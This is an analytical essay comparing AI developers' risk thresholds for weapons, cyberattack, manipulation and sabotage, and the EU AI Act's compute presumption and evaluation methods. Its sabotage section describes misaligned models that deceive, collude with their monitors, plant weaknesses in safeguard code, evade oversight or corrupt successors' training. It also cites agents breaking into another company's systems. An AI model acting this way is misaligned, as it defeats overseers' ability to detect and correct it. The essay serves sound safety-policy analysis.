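Google DeepMind's wording is the hardest for an outsider to apply, because the framework doesn't describe the reference scenarios or put a number on severe harm. Its CCL also requires "additional expected harm", which depends on how many people would attempt an attack as well as how much the model would help them. The CCL is therefore partly a risk threshold, and changes in the world could move it even if the model stayed the same. But Google DeepMind covers the widest range of weapons, including radiological and nuclear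 ones. OpenAI treats those only as a research topic, and Anthropic's current table leaves them out, although its 2025 threshold included them.

Anthropic's threshold for new weapons is the most carefully specified of these. The model must enable a well-resourced team to take a weapon from design to release when the team would otherwise have needed to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists. The weapon must be able to cause harm comparable to Covid-19 or worse. Footnotes explain nearly every term. For example, "a small number" means hundreds, and a well-resourced team might have millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates from top international programs. "Otherwise" refers to a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

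Anthropic rewrote this threshold in May 2026, saying that the new version would "better track the threat model of concern". In February, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had described the danger as moderately resourced groups making new weapons that could do damage "far beyond" that of Covid-19. The new version is stricter because it lowers the damage to the level of Covid-19, which brings more weapons within the threshold. But it is also laxer, because it counts only replacing a specialist, while the earlier description left open how the model might help. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds this reasonable as the main scenario but worries about considering no other. A model might help a team in ways that have little to do with expertise, for instance by making it much faster or harder to detect. The narrower wording does give testers a clearer question, since they can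 ask specialists whether the model's work would make them unnecessary.

OpenAI's Critical level also involves an expert, but as the person the model helps. The wording doesn't specify how expert this person must be. If it means a leading specialist, a model would probably cross Anthropic's threshold first, because advice that saves a team from hiring a specialist may add little to what the specialist knows. OpenAI also requires the new threat to be comparable to the agents that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention ranks as most dangerous, which spread easily and kill many of the people they infect.

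A model can also reach Critical without helping an expert, if someone can connect it to tools and equipment and it then completes the full production cycle of a biological threat with no human involved. On this route the threat can be either regulated or new, so a model with no original ideas in biology could still be Critical.

### One invented model under three schemes

Suppose a developer's model can advise a biology graduate well enough for the graduate to reproduce and release a known agent that could cause a catastrophe. The graduate could not have done this with a search engine and textbooks. The model can't replace a leading specialist, and it can only give advice, not control laboratory equipment.

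Under Anthropic's policy, the model is past the threshold for known weapons but below the one for new weapons. Under OpenAI's, it has High capability but not Critical. These results are about as clear as the wording allows, because both companies had a biology graduate in mind. Google DeepMind would have to estimate the expected harm. The model reaches the CCL if enough people might try and the agent is dangerous enough, but only the TCL if the expected harm is smaller but still significant.

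The three schemes come apart when one detail of the example changes.

| Change to the example | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| The graduate can make the agent but not release it | Below the threshold, read literally | High | Depends on the reference scenarios |
| The best models of 2023 could already give the same help | Unclear | High | Unchanged |
| The model can run the equipment and finish the job alone, and the agent is a regulated one | Still the known-weapons threshold | Critical | Still the CCL, if the expected harm is severe |
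| The agent could kill dozens of people at most | Below the threshold | Probably below High | At most the TCL, unless many attacks are likely |

The change to the equipment has the largest consequence. At OpenAI it moves the model from High to Critical, where the halt on development applies. Anthropic's table has no separate row for a model that does the laboratory work itself, so the same change would not move the model up. It could still affect how Anthropic assesses the risk, because a person with no training might then be able to make the weapon.

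The last row shows why even a rough damage figure is useful. OpenAI's High threshold contains no death toll, but the framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands, which suggests that an agent limited to dozens of victims falls outside the threshold. Google DeepMind's framework gives no such figure, so another company adopting its levels would have to set its own.

### Cyberattack

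Thresholds for cyberattack mostly don't specify who the model is helping. OpenAI looks at how much of an attack the model can carry out by itself. A model reaches its High threshold if it removes the bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for example by automating entire operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that are useful in real attacks.

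Critical requires the model to work against much stronger defenses. A model reaches it if, with no human involved, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks on them. It also reaches Critical if, given a general goal, it can devise and carry out a new strategy for attacking a hardened target. OpenAI is concerned that one person using such a model could hack military or industrial systems, or OpenAI itself.

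Google DeepMind has only one cyber level, a CCL with no TCL below it. A model reaches the CCL if it gives enough uplift with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm at a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. The wording contains nothing about automation. It is also nearly circular, because uplift is enough when it leads to severe harm, which the framework doesn't quantify.

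A model might let five criminals do the work of fifty but still need them to direct it at every stage. Google DeepMind could count such a model as reaching its cyberattack threshold if the extra attacks were damaging enough. Whether OpenAI would do the same depends on whether its High threshold requires automation. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* interprets the threshold as requiring it, and warns that AI might make human hackers far more effective before it automates anything. But the threshold refers to removing bottlenecks "including by" automating attacks, which could mean that automation is only one example of how a model might remove them, and OpenAI could add a sentence to clarify this.

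Some evidence suggests that this gap matters. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), which covers misuse from December 2025 to August 2026, accepts the danger of AI developing exploits at scale, which many commentators focus on. But it considers the risk more pronounced across all the steps of an attack, where AI lets attackers move faster and reach more targets with fewer resources. It measures uplift by the speed, scale and depth of attackers' activity. A threshold triggered only by full automation would miss much of this uplift.

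The same commentary on OpenAI's framework described the Critical threshold as sounding "extremely high". Sixteen months after publishing the framework, OpenAI was slowing the release of Astra because it couldn't rule out that the model had Critical cyber capability, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for cyberattack and doesn't explain why. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary on the October 2024 version, records that Anthropic didn't set one then either, but said cyber operations "require significant investigation".

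The nearest thing to a stated reason is an appendix to the February 2026 Risk Report. There Anthropic argues that it will develop better safeguards by concentrating on a few threats than by spreading itself thin over many. It puts its work on cyberattack among the other research it does, as something its threat intelligence team monitors in order to develop defenses. It then gives its criteria for choosing the few. They include:

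- high potential damage combined with a high likelihood of that damage;
- a clear role for AI in creating the risk;
- a scenario that looks plausible in the light of history, with lower priority for kinds of attack that have been rare or caused less damage;
- how far work on this threat would help with others;
- how hard it would be to notice early warning signs and respond.

Anthropic doesn't apply these criteria to cyberattack in the appendix, but it could point out that cyberattacks are common and have rarely killed many people, and that small attacks give warning of larger ones. The commentary on OpenAI's framework similarly argues that when a developer runs a model on its own computers, small-scale misuse will probably come first, and the developer can then withdraw the model. Anthropic's policy also reserves the word "catastrophic" for the most severe harms, such as threats to human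 existence or the destabilization of global systems, and few cyberattacks would qualify.

Mowshowitz calls the omission "odd". He understands the argument that cyberattack isn't catastrophic enough on its own, but thinks that in practice Anthropic needs to deal with it. He seems right, mainly because a model with cyber skills might also get past the controls on every other danger, as OpenAI's framework notes. By Anthropic's own criteria, a threat should get higher priority if solving it helps with other threats.

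Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for cyberattack, but the company's proposed framework for government regulation of AI developers lists offensive cyber operations as a priority among catastrophic risks, alongside biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. The two documents might use "catastrophic" differently, since the Responsible Scaling Policy avoids legal definitions and leaves them to separate compliance documents.

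Anthropic's Risk Reports only have to cover the threats in its table, which omits cyberattack, so telling the public how that threat is rated is optional. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the second such report, found no cyber chapter or rating in it, but concluded that cyber was the biggest single reason for the changes since February.

### Persuasion and manipulation

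OpenAI's first framework tracked persuasion, but version 2 removed it in April 2025. Google DeepMind added a level for harmful manipulation that September. Anthropic's table has no row for persuasion or manipulation.

OpenAI gave two reasons. It believes that many of the problems with AI persuasion need solutions "at a systemic or societal level", and it judged that the risks don't meet the framework's criteria for severe harm. It didn't say which criterion persuasion fails, but the most likely is the requirement that the harm be immediate or impossible to remedy, because propaganda usually takes time to work and other people can answer it. OpenAI still forbids the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and still investigates influence operations. It also works with an industry group on ways to mark where images and other media came from, and has supported state laws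 on the subject in Florida and California.

In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced Google DeepMind's new level for manipulation. They said it put into practice the company's research on how generative AI manipulates people, and promised further work on understanding and measuring the risk. Their reason for the level seems to have been that the research was advanced enough to support a first attempt at a threshold. They didn't argue that manipulation had become more dangerous.

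A model reaches that threshold if people could misuse its ability to manipulate to change beliefs and behavior "systematically and substantially" in certain high-stakes contexts, in a way that would reasonably result in severe expected harm. The change must come about through interactions with the model, which makes the threshold much narrower. A chatbot that talked thousands of users into a disastrous action could cross it, but a model that wrote false articles for people to read elsewhere probably wouldn't, because the readers never interact with the model. The framework doesn't list the high-stakes contexts.

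The companies disagree less about the danger than these decisions suggest. Google DeepMind says it doesn't recommend very costly security for such models because the harm would come relatively slowly and society could defend itself. OpenAI plausibly made its decision for the same reasons. Its criteria exclude slow and remediable harms from its framework. Google DeepMind's only test for including a harm is whether it could be severe, and it considers how quickly the harm would come when deciding how much protection to recommend.

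*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* agreed with dropping persuasion but still expressed some concern about manipulation and deception. That distinction seems useful. A model that changes people's political opinions is mostly a problem for elections and the media, and a release decision can do little about that problem. A model that can manipulate the particular people it talks to could also manipulate its developer's staff. Google DeepMind's wording is closer to the second danger, though it describes people misusing a model, not one that manipulates on its own initiative.

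An exploratory threshold gives the company a reason to test for the ability before each major release, though a poor test may give false comfort. That risk is probably worth taking, since Google DeepMind admits that research on severe manipulation is at an early stage and that the company may substantially change the threshold.

### Sabotage by a misaligned model

When the danger is the model itself, there is no person it helps, so two of the four choices don't apply. Anthropic instead adds a condition about the model's position. A model crosses the "high-stakes settings" threshold if people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it has a "moderate capacity" for pursuing goals on its own and for subterfuge. Together, these must make it plausible that the model could commit sabotage that permanently and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe.

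Anthropic's table therefore has the heading "Capability or usage threshold". The same model could be below the threshold while a few researchers try it out and above it a month later, once it is writing most of the company's code. For now Anthropic expects the threshold to apply mainly inside large AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about whether they are safe. It may later apply to governments. Sabotage is generally irreversible only if it goes unnoticed, since people who notice it can usually undo it.

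The damage from sabotage is an increase in the probability of a catastrophe. Anthropic's February Risk Report gives a proportional increase of 50% or more as an example of a very large one. If sabotage raises the chance of a global catastrophe from 2% to 3%, it adds one percentage point, so its expected harm is half that of the original danger. Anthropic uses this reasoning to justify ranking sabotage close to the catastrophes themselves, even though corrupting a safety test does not itself kill anyone.

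It is less clear whether honest mistakes count. The February report included models that make innocent mistakes in particularly high-stakes situations. By August, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had explicitly excluded sloppy code and honest mistakes from the scenario. He objects that this leaves out too much, and cites the incident at OpenAI in which AI agents broke into another company's systems. In his view, most of the harm there was incidental to what the agents were trying to do, and it included damage to the process for training models. A company trying to prevent such damage would want to count it whether or not the model intended it. But a threshold that included every serious bug would also cover ordinary software, so Anthropic has some reason to limit the threshold to misalignment.

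Google DeepMind's TCL for stealth and situational awareness depends on what the model can do, regardless of where the company uses it. A model reaches this level once the company "cannot rule out" a serious loss of human control. This wording makes the threshold strict because missing evidence counts against the model, whereas a model reaches the weapons levels only if it provides uplift. Google DeepMind treats the stealth level as the point where misalignment risks may begin, and uses its CCLs for AI research to mark where they could become severe.

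The company also considers the model's propensities, meaning what it tends to do rather than what it can do. It can accept a model past this level if it judges that the model is very unlikely to have dangerous propensities. This is reasonable in principle, since a capable model is safer if it is trustworthy. But the exception is awkward here, because a model reaches this level by being good at evading the kind of oversight that would reveal its propensities.

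OpenAI has no threshold for sabotage. It lists "Undermining Safeguards" among its Research Categories and describes it as both an ability and a propensity. Examples include deceiving people, colluding with the AI systems that are supposed to oversee the model, and planting weaknesses in the code of safeguards over time. The framework's potential response is to require that OpenAI's argument for its safeguards hold up despite this behavior, but this applies only if the model also has High or Critical capability in a Tracked Category. The framework therefore treats sabotage as something that could defeat protections against other dangers. A model that was good only at sabotage would not trigger the response, although it would probably be a strong programmer and might well have reached High in cyberattack already.

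The three approaches can classify the same model differently. A model with only moderate skill at hiding its actions could cross Anthropic's threshold but not Google DeepMind's if a company has let it run most of the company's research with little supervision. A very stealthy model that has never left a sealed test environment would cross Google DeepMind's threshold, which describes what a model could do without additional safeguards, but might not cross Anthropic's, because nobody relies on the model yet. OpenAI would treat both models alike unless one of them had also reached High in a Tracked Category.

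## Counting training compute for the EU's 10^25 FLOP presumption

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it, which makes it a model with systemic risk. Regulators can apply this threshold without deciding who counts as a novice or how much help is significant, but they and companies argue about which computation to count and whether a figure from 2023 still identifies the right models.

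### From the presumption to the duties

The Act defines high-impact capabilities as ones that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". Under Article 51, the European Commission, the EU's executive, can specify benchmarks and other tools for judging whether a model has them. Until it does, the compute presumption is the main way to identify such models. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it interprets the rules. They don't bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

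A provider, the Act's term for whoever puts a model on the EU market under its own name, must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. Companies allocate computing power before a large training run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the run begins. The notification must give this estimate to two significant figures and explain the method, and it may arrive months before anyone can test the model.

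A provider whose estimate falls below the threshold still has to track the total, because further training might push the model over it. The Commission treats everything the same provider does to a model after the main training run as part of that model's lifecycle, so a company can't restart the count by renaming a further-trained version.

With the notification, the provider may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The natural way is to show that the model isn't among the most advanced, using actual or forecast benchmark results and details such as its size and training data. The provider has the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. It can't rely on its safeguards, because the Commission regards those as a way of managing the risk rather than as evidence that there is none. If the Commission accepts the argument,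 the duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

The comparison is with the most advanced models at the time of notification, so the Commission expects the bar to rise. A model might count as high-impact one year, while an equally capable model released two years later might not. Company thresholds mostly don't depend on what other models can do. For example, a model that can help a novice make a known weapon reaches OpenAI's High level even if many better models exist.

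The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. An annex to the Act lists the criteria. *CHAPTER V*, an annotated copy of these articles by the law firm Hannes Snellman, includes a recital with examples: the quality or size of the training data, the number of users, the model's autonomy, and the tools it can use. A fairly small model could therefore qualify because millions of people rely on it. The provider may ask for a reassessment after six months, but it needs new reasons. If a provider fails to notify the Commission when required, the Commission can still designate the model and fine the provider. The Commission must publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets.

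Article 55 then gives the provider four main duties. It must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. Publishing the weights under an open licence doesn't exempt a provider from these duties. None of them is an if-then commitment, because the Article doesn't name a capability or the safeguard it should trigger.

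The Act is less clear about models that a company never releases. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The guidelines narrow this exception by treating a model as on the market if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others. A model that only does AI research inside the company could be covered or excluded. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have rules for such models, so their voluntary frameworks may cover models that the Act does not.

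### Working out the total

For many language models the arithmetic fits on one line:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are mainly the model's weights, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. For each token, the model does about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six.

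Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and learned from 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly four times the threshold, and it matches the estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the compute behind AI models. A model with 30 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens comes out well below the line:

6 × (3 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP

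The smaller model would need about 56 trillion tokens to reach 10^25.

The formula suits dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, so using the full count would overstate their compute. A provider can instead calculate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the running time in seconds, the chips' peak speed and the fraction of that speed they achieve. In one of the Commission's examples, training an image model took 200,000 chip-hours on chips running at half their peak of 300 trillion operations a second, which comes to about 10^23 FLOP. At the same rate, 10,000 chips would take about eleven weeks to reach 10^25.

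Providers may use any method they think is accurate to within 30%, so a company could in good faith report 8 × 10^24 FLOP when the true figure was 1.04 × 10^25, just over the threshold. This hardly matters for most frontier models, because they are far past 10^25.

### What the formula leaves out

The simple formula covers only the tokens a model trains on. For the 10^25 threshold, the Commission wants providers to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, with some exceptions.

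| Counts towards 10^25 FLOP | Doesn't count |
|---|---|
| Main training run, fine-tuning and anything else that directly updates the model's parameters | Evaluations and adversarial testing |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training other models whose weights the developer merges into this one | Training the parent model in distillation |
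| | Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during training |
| | Experiments that help only by teaching the researchers something |

Reinforcement learning is the largest common omission from the compute count for a model that reasons at length. The model makes many attempts at a task, and the developer adjusts it to favor the attempts that score well. The Commission's general rule seems to cover both the attempts and the adjustments. If the 30-billion-parameter model writes 10 trillion tokens of attempts and then trains on all of them, the writing takes about two operations per parameter per token, or 6 × 10^23 FLOP, and the training takes another 1.8 × 10^24. The total almost doubles, from 2.7 × 10^24 to 5.1 × 10^24 FLOP, but remains below the 10^25 threshold.

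In distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a larger one, the small model's compute total depends on whether the larger model's text was already public. Suppose Llama 3.1 405B writes 10 trillion of a small model's 15 trillion training tokens, which takes about 8.1 × 10^24 FLOP. If the developer keeps that text private, the small model's total is 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP, and the developer must notify the Commission. If the same text was already publicly accessible, the total is only 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, so two identical models could be on opposite sides of the threshold. Neither total includes the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the larger model, even though much of the small model's ability comes from that training.

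The Commission had a practical reason to exempt public synthetic text, since nobody can reliably separate it from the rest of the internet. It also makes some sense not to count the parent model's training compute again for every model that learns from it. But a developer can use these exceptions to build a capable model with a low official compute total, and the rules then cover that model only if the Commission designates it.

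The threshold also excludes compute used to run the model. A reasoning model can do better on a hard question by working on it for longer, without any more training. Epoch AI declined to estimate the training compute of OpenAI's o1 from its benchmark scores because, with the extra computation at run time, the usual relationship between training compute and scores no longer holds.

### The 10^23 marker and the one-third rule

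A much lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, helps determine whether a model is general-purpose at all. The Commission treats a model as probably general-purpose if its training used more than that and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The provider then has lighter duties, mainly to document the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

The figure is roughly what developers use to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. The draft guidelines set it at 10^22, as a comparison in Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) shows. The Commission raised it after deciding that several of its smaller examples were non-commercial research models and unrepresentative of what the Act should cover. The figure is only an indication. For example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP isn't general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech.

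Under the one-third rule, a company that modifies another company's model, such as by fine-tuning it, becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. If the company can't find out or estimate the original compute, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. If the modification exceeds the limit and the original model was classified as having systemic risk, the modified model keeps that status, so the new provider must notify the Commission and take on the Article 55 duties.

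The Commission acknowledges that few modifications reach the one-third threshold and describes the rule as forward-looking. The rule usefully spares the thousands of businesses that make small adjustments, but it is poorly suited to the danger from open weights, because removing a model's refusals takes only a tiny fraction of the original compute. The threshold is only an indicator of the underlying standard, which is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission could therefore make an exception, but people who remove safeguards for harmful purposes are unlikely to notify anyone.

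### How the Code of Practice brings capability back in

The Code of Practice turns the broad duties of Article 55 into specific measures. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it in July 2025. The Commission accepts the Code as an adequate way to show compliance, according to Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models*. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign has the same legal duties and must show compliance another way.

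The Code's safety and security chapter, one of three, applies to providers of models with systemic risk. Each signatory writes a framework for assessing and managing those risks. For each systemic risk, it defines its own tiers, mainly by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. The signatory also explains which safeguards it expects to need at each tier, and it may go ahead with a model only if it judges the remaining risks acceptable.

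Whether a model is covered therefore depends on its training compute, while its developer's obligations depend on what the model can do. Suppose one signatory has two models, trained with 2 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and both can help only with routine tasks in a cyberattack. Both are probably in the lowest cyber tier, despite the tenfold difference. If further training enables the smaller one to break into well-defended networks, it moves to a higher tier and needs stronger safeguards, even if that training took very little compute. A third model, trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, could have the same ability without being assigned a tier, unless the Commission designated it.

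Signatories define their own tiers, so the same wording problems arise. Here, however, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, receives the framework and can challenge it.

The Code also covers some dangers that companies have left out of their own schemes. Signatories must consider four risks in every case:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks;
- loss of control;
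- cyberattack;
- harmful manipulation.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, and OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. Both companies have signed the Code, so they still have to address these risks for the AI Office.

Signatories must also say who is responsible for the risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four roles they must allocate: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. This is much more specific than the unnamed "appropriate governance function" in Google DeepMind's framework.

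The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48's Arabic-language article *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Meta said in July 2025 that it would not sign, according to PPC Land.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, order corrective steps and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Fines for model providers can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025, such as Llama 3.1, have until August 2027 to comply.

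The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One went to developers, including some of the most advanced, and asked about safety, security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks. A request doesn't mean that a company has broken the rules, but if the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself.

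Parliament and the member states amended the AI Act in July 2026 but left the threshold unchanged. None of the 43 amending points in the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changes Article 51. The Omnibus delays the rules for "high-risk" systems, a separate category that covers uses such as education and credit scoring, and keeps the Commission's power to change the compute figure without a new law. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, would each have three months to object to such a change, and that period could be extended by another three.

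### Whether 10^25 is still the right figure

In its late-2024 Q&A, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, the European Commission said that the 10^25 FLOP threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models. A handful of companies made such models then, and training one at the threshold cost tens of millions of euros. By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models that it estimated at 10^25 FLOP or more, and another 22 that were probably below the threshold but that it couldn't rule out.

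These counts are approximate because many developers don't publish the information Epoch AI needs to calculate training compute directly. In those cases, Epoch AI estimates compute from benchmark scores, with an average error of a factor of 2.2. An error of that size could easily put a model near the threshold on the wrong side of it.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that the number of models above 10^25 FLOP will grow to between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) assumes that the compute used in the largest training run grows 4.6-fold each year. At that rate, it grows tenfold relative to a fixed threshold about every eighteen months. The same paper projects around 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

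This is the main case for raising the figure. A regulator can examine a few dozen models closely, but probably not hundreds. Many of those models would also fall far short of the most advanced, which are the ones the Act's definition describes. France and Germany pushed for a higher figure to ease the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who has warned about the dangers of AI, also supported a revision, so the dispute isn't only between industry and its critics.

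California and New York set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP in their frontier AI laws, which require developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. California's count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Both states use the figure to define a frontier model, whereas the EU uses its figure as a presumption that a provider can rebut.

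Raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP would greatly reduce the number of models it covers. Of the models on Epoch AI's list with a numerical estimate, only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 were above 10^26. The higher threshold would have excluded Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4 and both listed models from France's Mistral.

One argument against raising the threshold is that a dangerous model can still do harm after a better one comes out. If a model can guide a biology graduate through making a pathogen, the graduate can still use it two years later. Society might have adapted by then, as the Commission's 2024 answers allowed, but the Commission would have to check. Better algorithms also let developers get more ability from the same compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. The German trade article *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* argues that an efficient model below the threshold could be more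 dangerous than an inefficient one just above it.

Epoch AI's accuracy checks include an example of such efficiency. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which is below the EU threshold. Epoch AI's method estimated 1.5 × 10^25 from its benchmark scores alone, which is above the threshold. The gap is within the method's normal error, and general benchmarks don't measure danger, but the example shows that a model below the threshold can perform like one above it.

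Compute still has advantages as a first filter. It can be estimated before training, it combines a model's size and the amount of training data in one number, and it costs almost nothing to check compared with a laboratory trial. The Commission calls it an "imperfect proxy" and says it will keep looking for other criteria that are easy to use, especially for small companies. The proxy does the most harm when people treat it as a measure of danger rather than as a way to decide which models to examine.

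The right figure depends on what the presumption is for. A threshold of 10^25 is already too low to single out the models nearest the frontier, and it will become less suitable over time. A low figure is safer if the aim is to find models that could help cause a catastrophe, and providers of harmless models can try to rebut the presumption. But the easiest way to rebut it is to show that a model is behind the frontier, which doesn't prove that the model is harmless.

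A higher figure would be reasonable if the Commission were ready to designate dangerous models that fell below it, but there is some reason to doubt that it is. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), citing an internal note seen by the news service MLex, listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities and the systemic-risk criteria among the work to set aside. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to changing the figure, though tens of models were expected to pass it in the coming months. The Commission should probably decide how it will use designation before raising the figure, because each increase would leave more models that only designation could cover.

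## Testing whether a model has crossed a threshold

Regulators can use training compute to pick out the models worth examining, but finding out what those models can do requires tests, which developers call capability evaluations. Nobody can realistically test the most serious abilities, so testers measure something safer and then debate how much the results reveal about those abilities.

Anthropic described two kinds of evaluation in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4. (A system card is the document a developer publishes about a model's tests and safeguards when releasing it.) Testers use a rule-out evaluation to establish that a model is below a threshold. If the model fails tasks that any dangerous model could do, it isn't dangerous in that way yet. A rule-in evaluation, which testers use to establish that a model is above the threshold, has to be much harder and typically involves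 trials with human participants. Most of Anthropic's evaluations were rule-out evaluations.

### From a threshold to a judgment

Testers first turn the threshold into a threat model, an account of who might cause the harm, by what route, and at which steps they would need help. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which was in force when the company released Opus 4, required a compelling case that Anthropic had found the most likely and most consequential threat models. It also required a case that no untested route carried substantial risk. The second case is harder to make because it covers routes that nobody at the company has thought of.

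When testing Opus 4, Anthropic focused on pandemics and on whether the model could help with long sequences of difficult steps rather than provide single dangerous facts. It ran no chemical weapons tests of its own and drew on analysis by government institutes in Britain and the United States. The US National Nuclear Security Administration assessed nuclear and radiological risks and gave Anthropic only high-level results, because the details are secret.

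The next step is to choose proxy tasks, which stand in for the steps where an attacker would get stuck. A proxy is good for ruling out a capability if anyone who had that capability could also do the proxy. For automated AI research, Anthropic chose software engineering tasks that take a person two to eight hours. A model that can't do a wide range of these tasks on its own can't replace a researcher, so the company didn't have to test for the full threshold until a model could.

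Testers next try to bring out everything the model can do, which is called elicitation. A model that refuses a question scores zero on it even if it could answer correctly, and someone who stole the model or was skilled at jailbreaking could get past the refusal. When Anthropic has a "helpful-only" version, without the safeguards that make a model refuse, it therefore tests that version. It also gives the model search, specialist software and time to reason, and testers study its failures and rewrite their prompts. But on one virology task, the finished models did better than the helpful-only versions, so testing only the helpful-only versions would have underestimated the models.

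Testers also set an alert level, a score that worries them but is below the point where they think the danger begins. Two of the Opus 4 evaluations asked the model to design workflows and laboratory protocols for acquiring a virus. A score under 50% counted as evidence that the model had not crossed the threshold, a score over 80% counted as evidence that it had, and anything between called for more testing. Given five attempts at each task, Opus 4 scored 83% on one evaluation and 72% on the other. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5%, both in the middle range.

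Finally, someone has to judge what the results show. Opus 4 scored above the upper cut-off on one task, but biosecurity experts still caught it making critical errors, and Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required the company to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. Anthropic expected that it might be in this position for a long time, with models that weren't demonstrably close to a threshold but that it couldn't show were far enough below one either. This rule probably mattered more than any of the cut-offs, since so many results were inconclusive.

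### What each kind of test can show

Developers use four main kinds of test for weapons thresholds.

| Test | What happens | What a poor result shows | What a strong result shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge test | The model answers set questions | It almost certainly can't guide a weapons project | It knows the material, but may or may not be able to guide anyone |
| Agent task | The model works through many steps with software tools | It can't yet do that part of the work alone | It can do the part of the work that happens on a computer |
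| Expert red-teaming | Specialists question the model at length, looking for dangerous help | These experts got little from it in the time they had | Particular steps where it would help an attacker |
| Uplift trial | One group works with the model and another without it | The model adds little for people like these on this task | The model makes people like these better at this task |

Knowledge tests are cheap, and they are the only kind that outsiders can easily compare across companies and over time. Ho and Berg (2025) report in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that in June 2025 these tests made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Their quality varies a lot. One widely used set resembles a science quiz. In part of another, the model has to find errors that the test's makers planted in published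 laboratory protocols, although a real attacker could look up the correct protocol.

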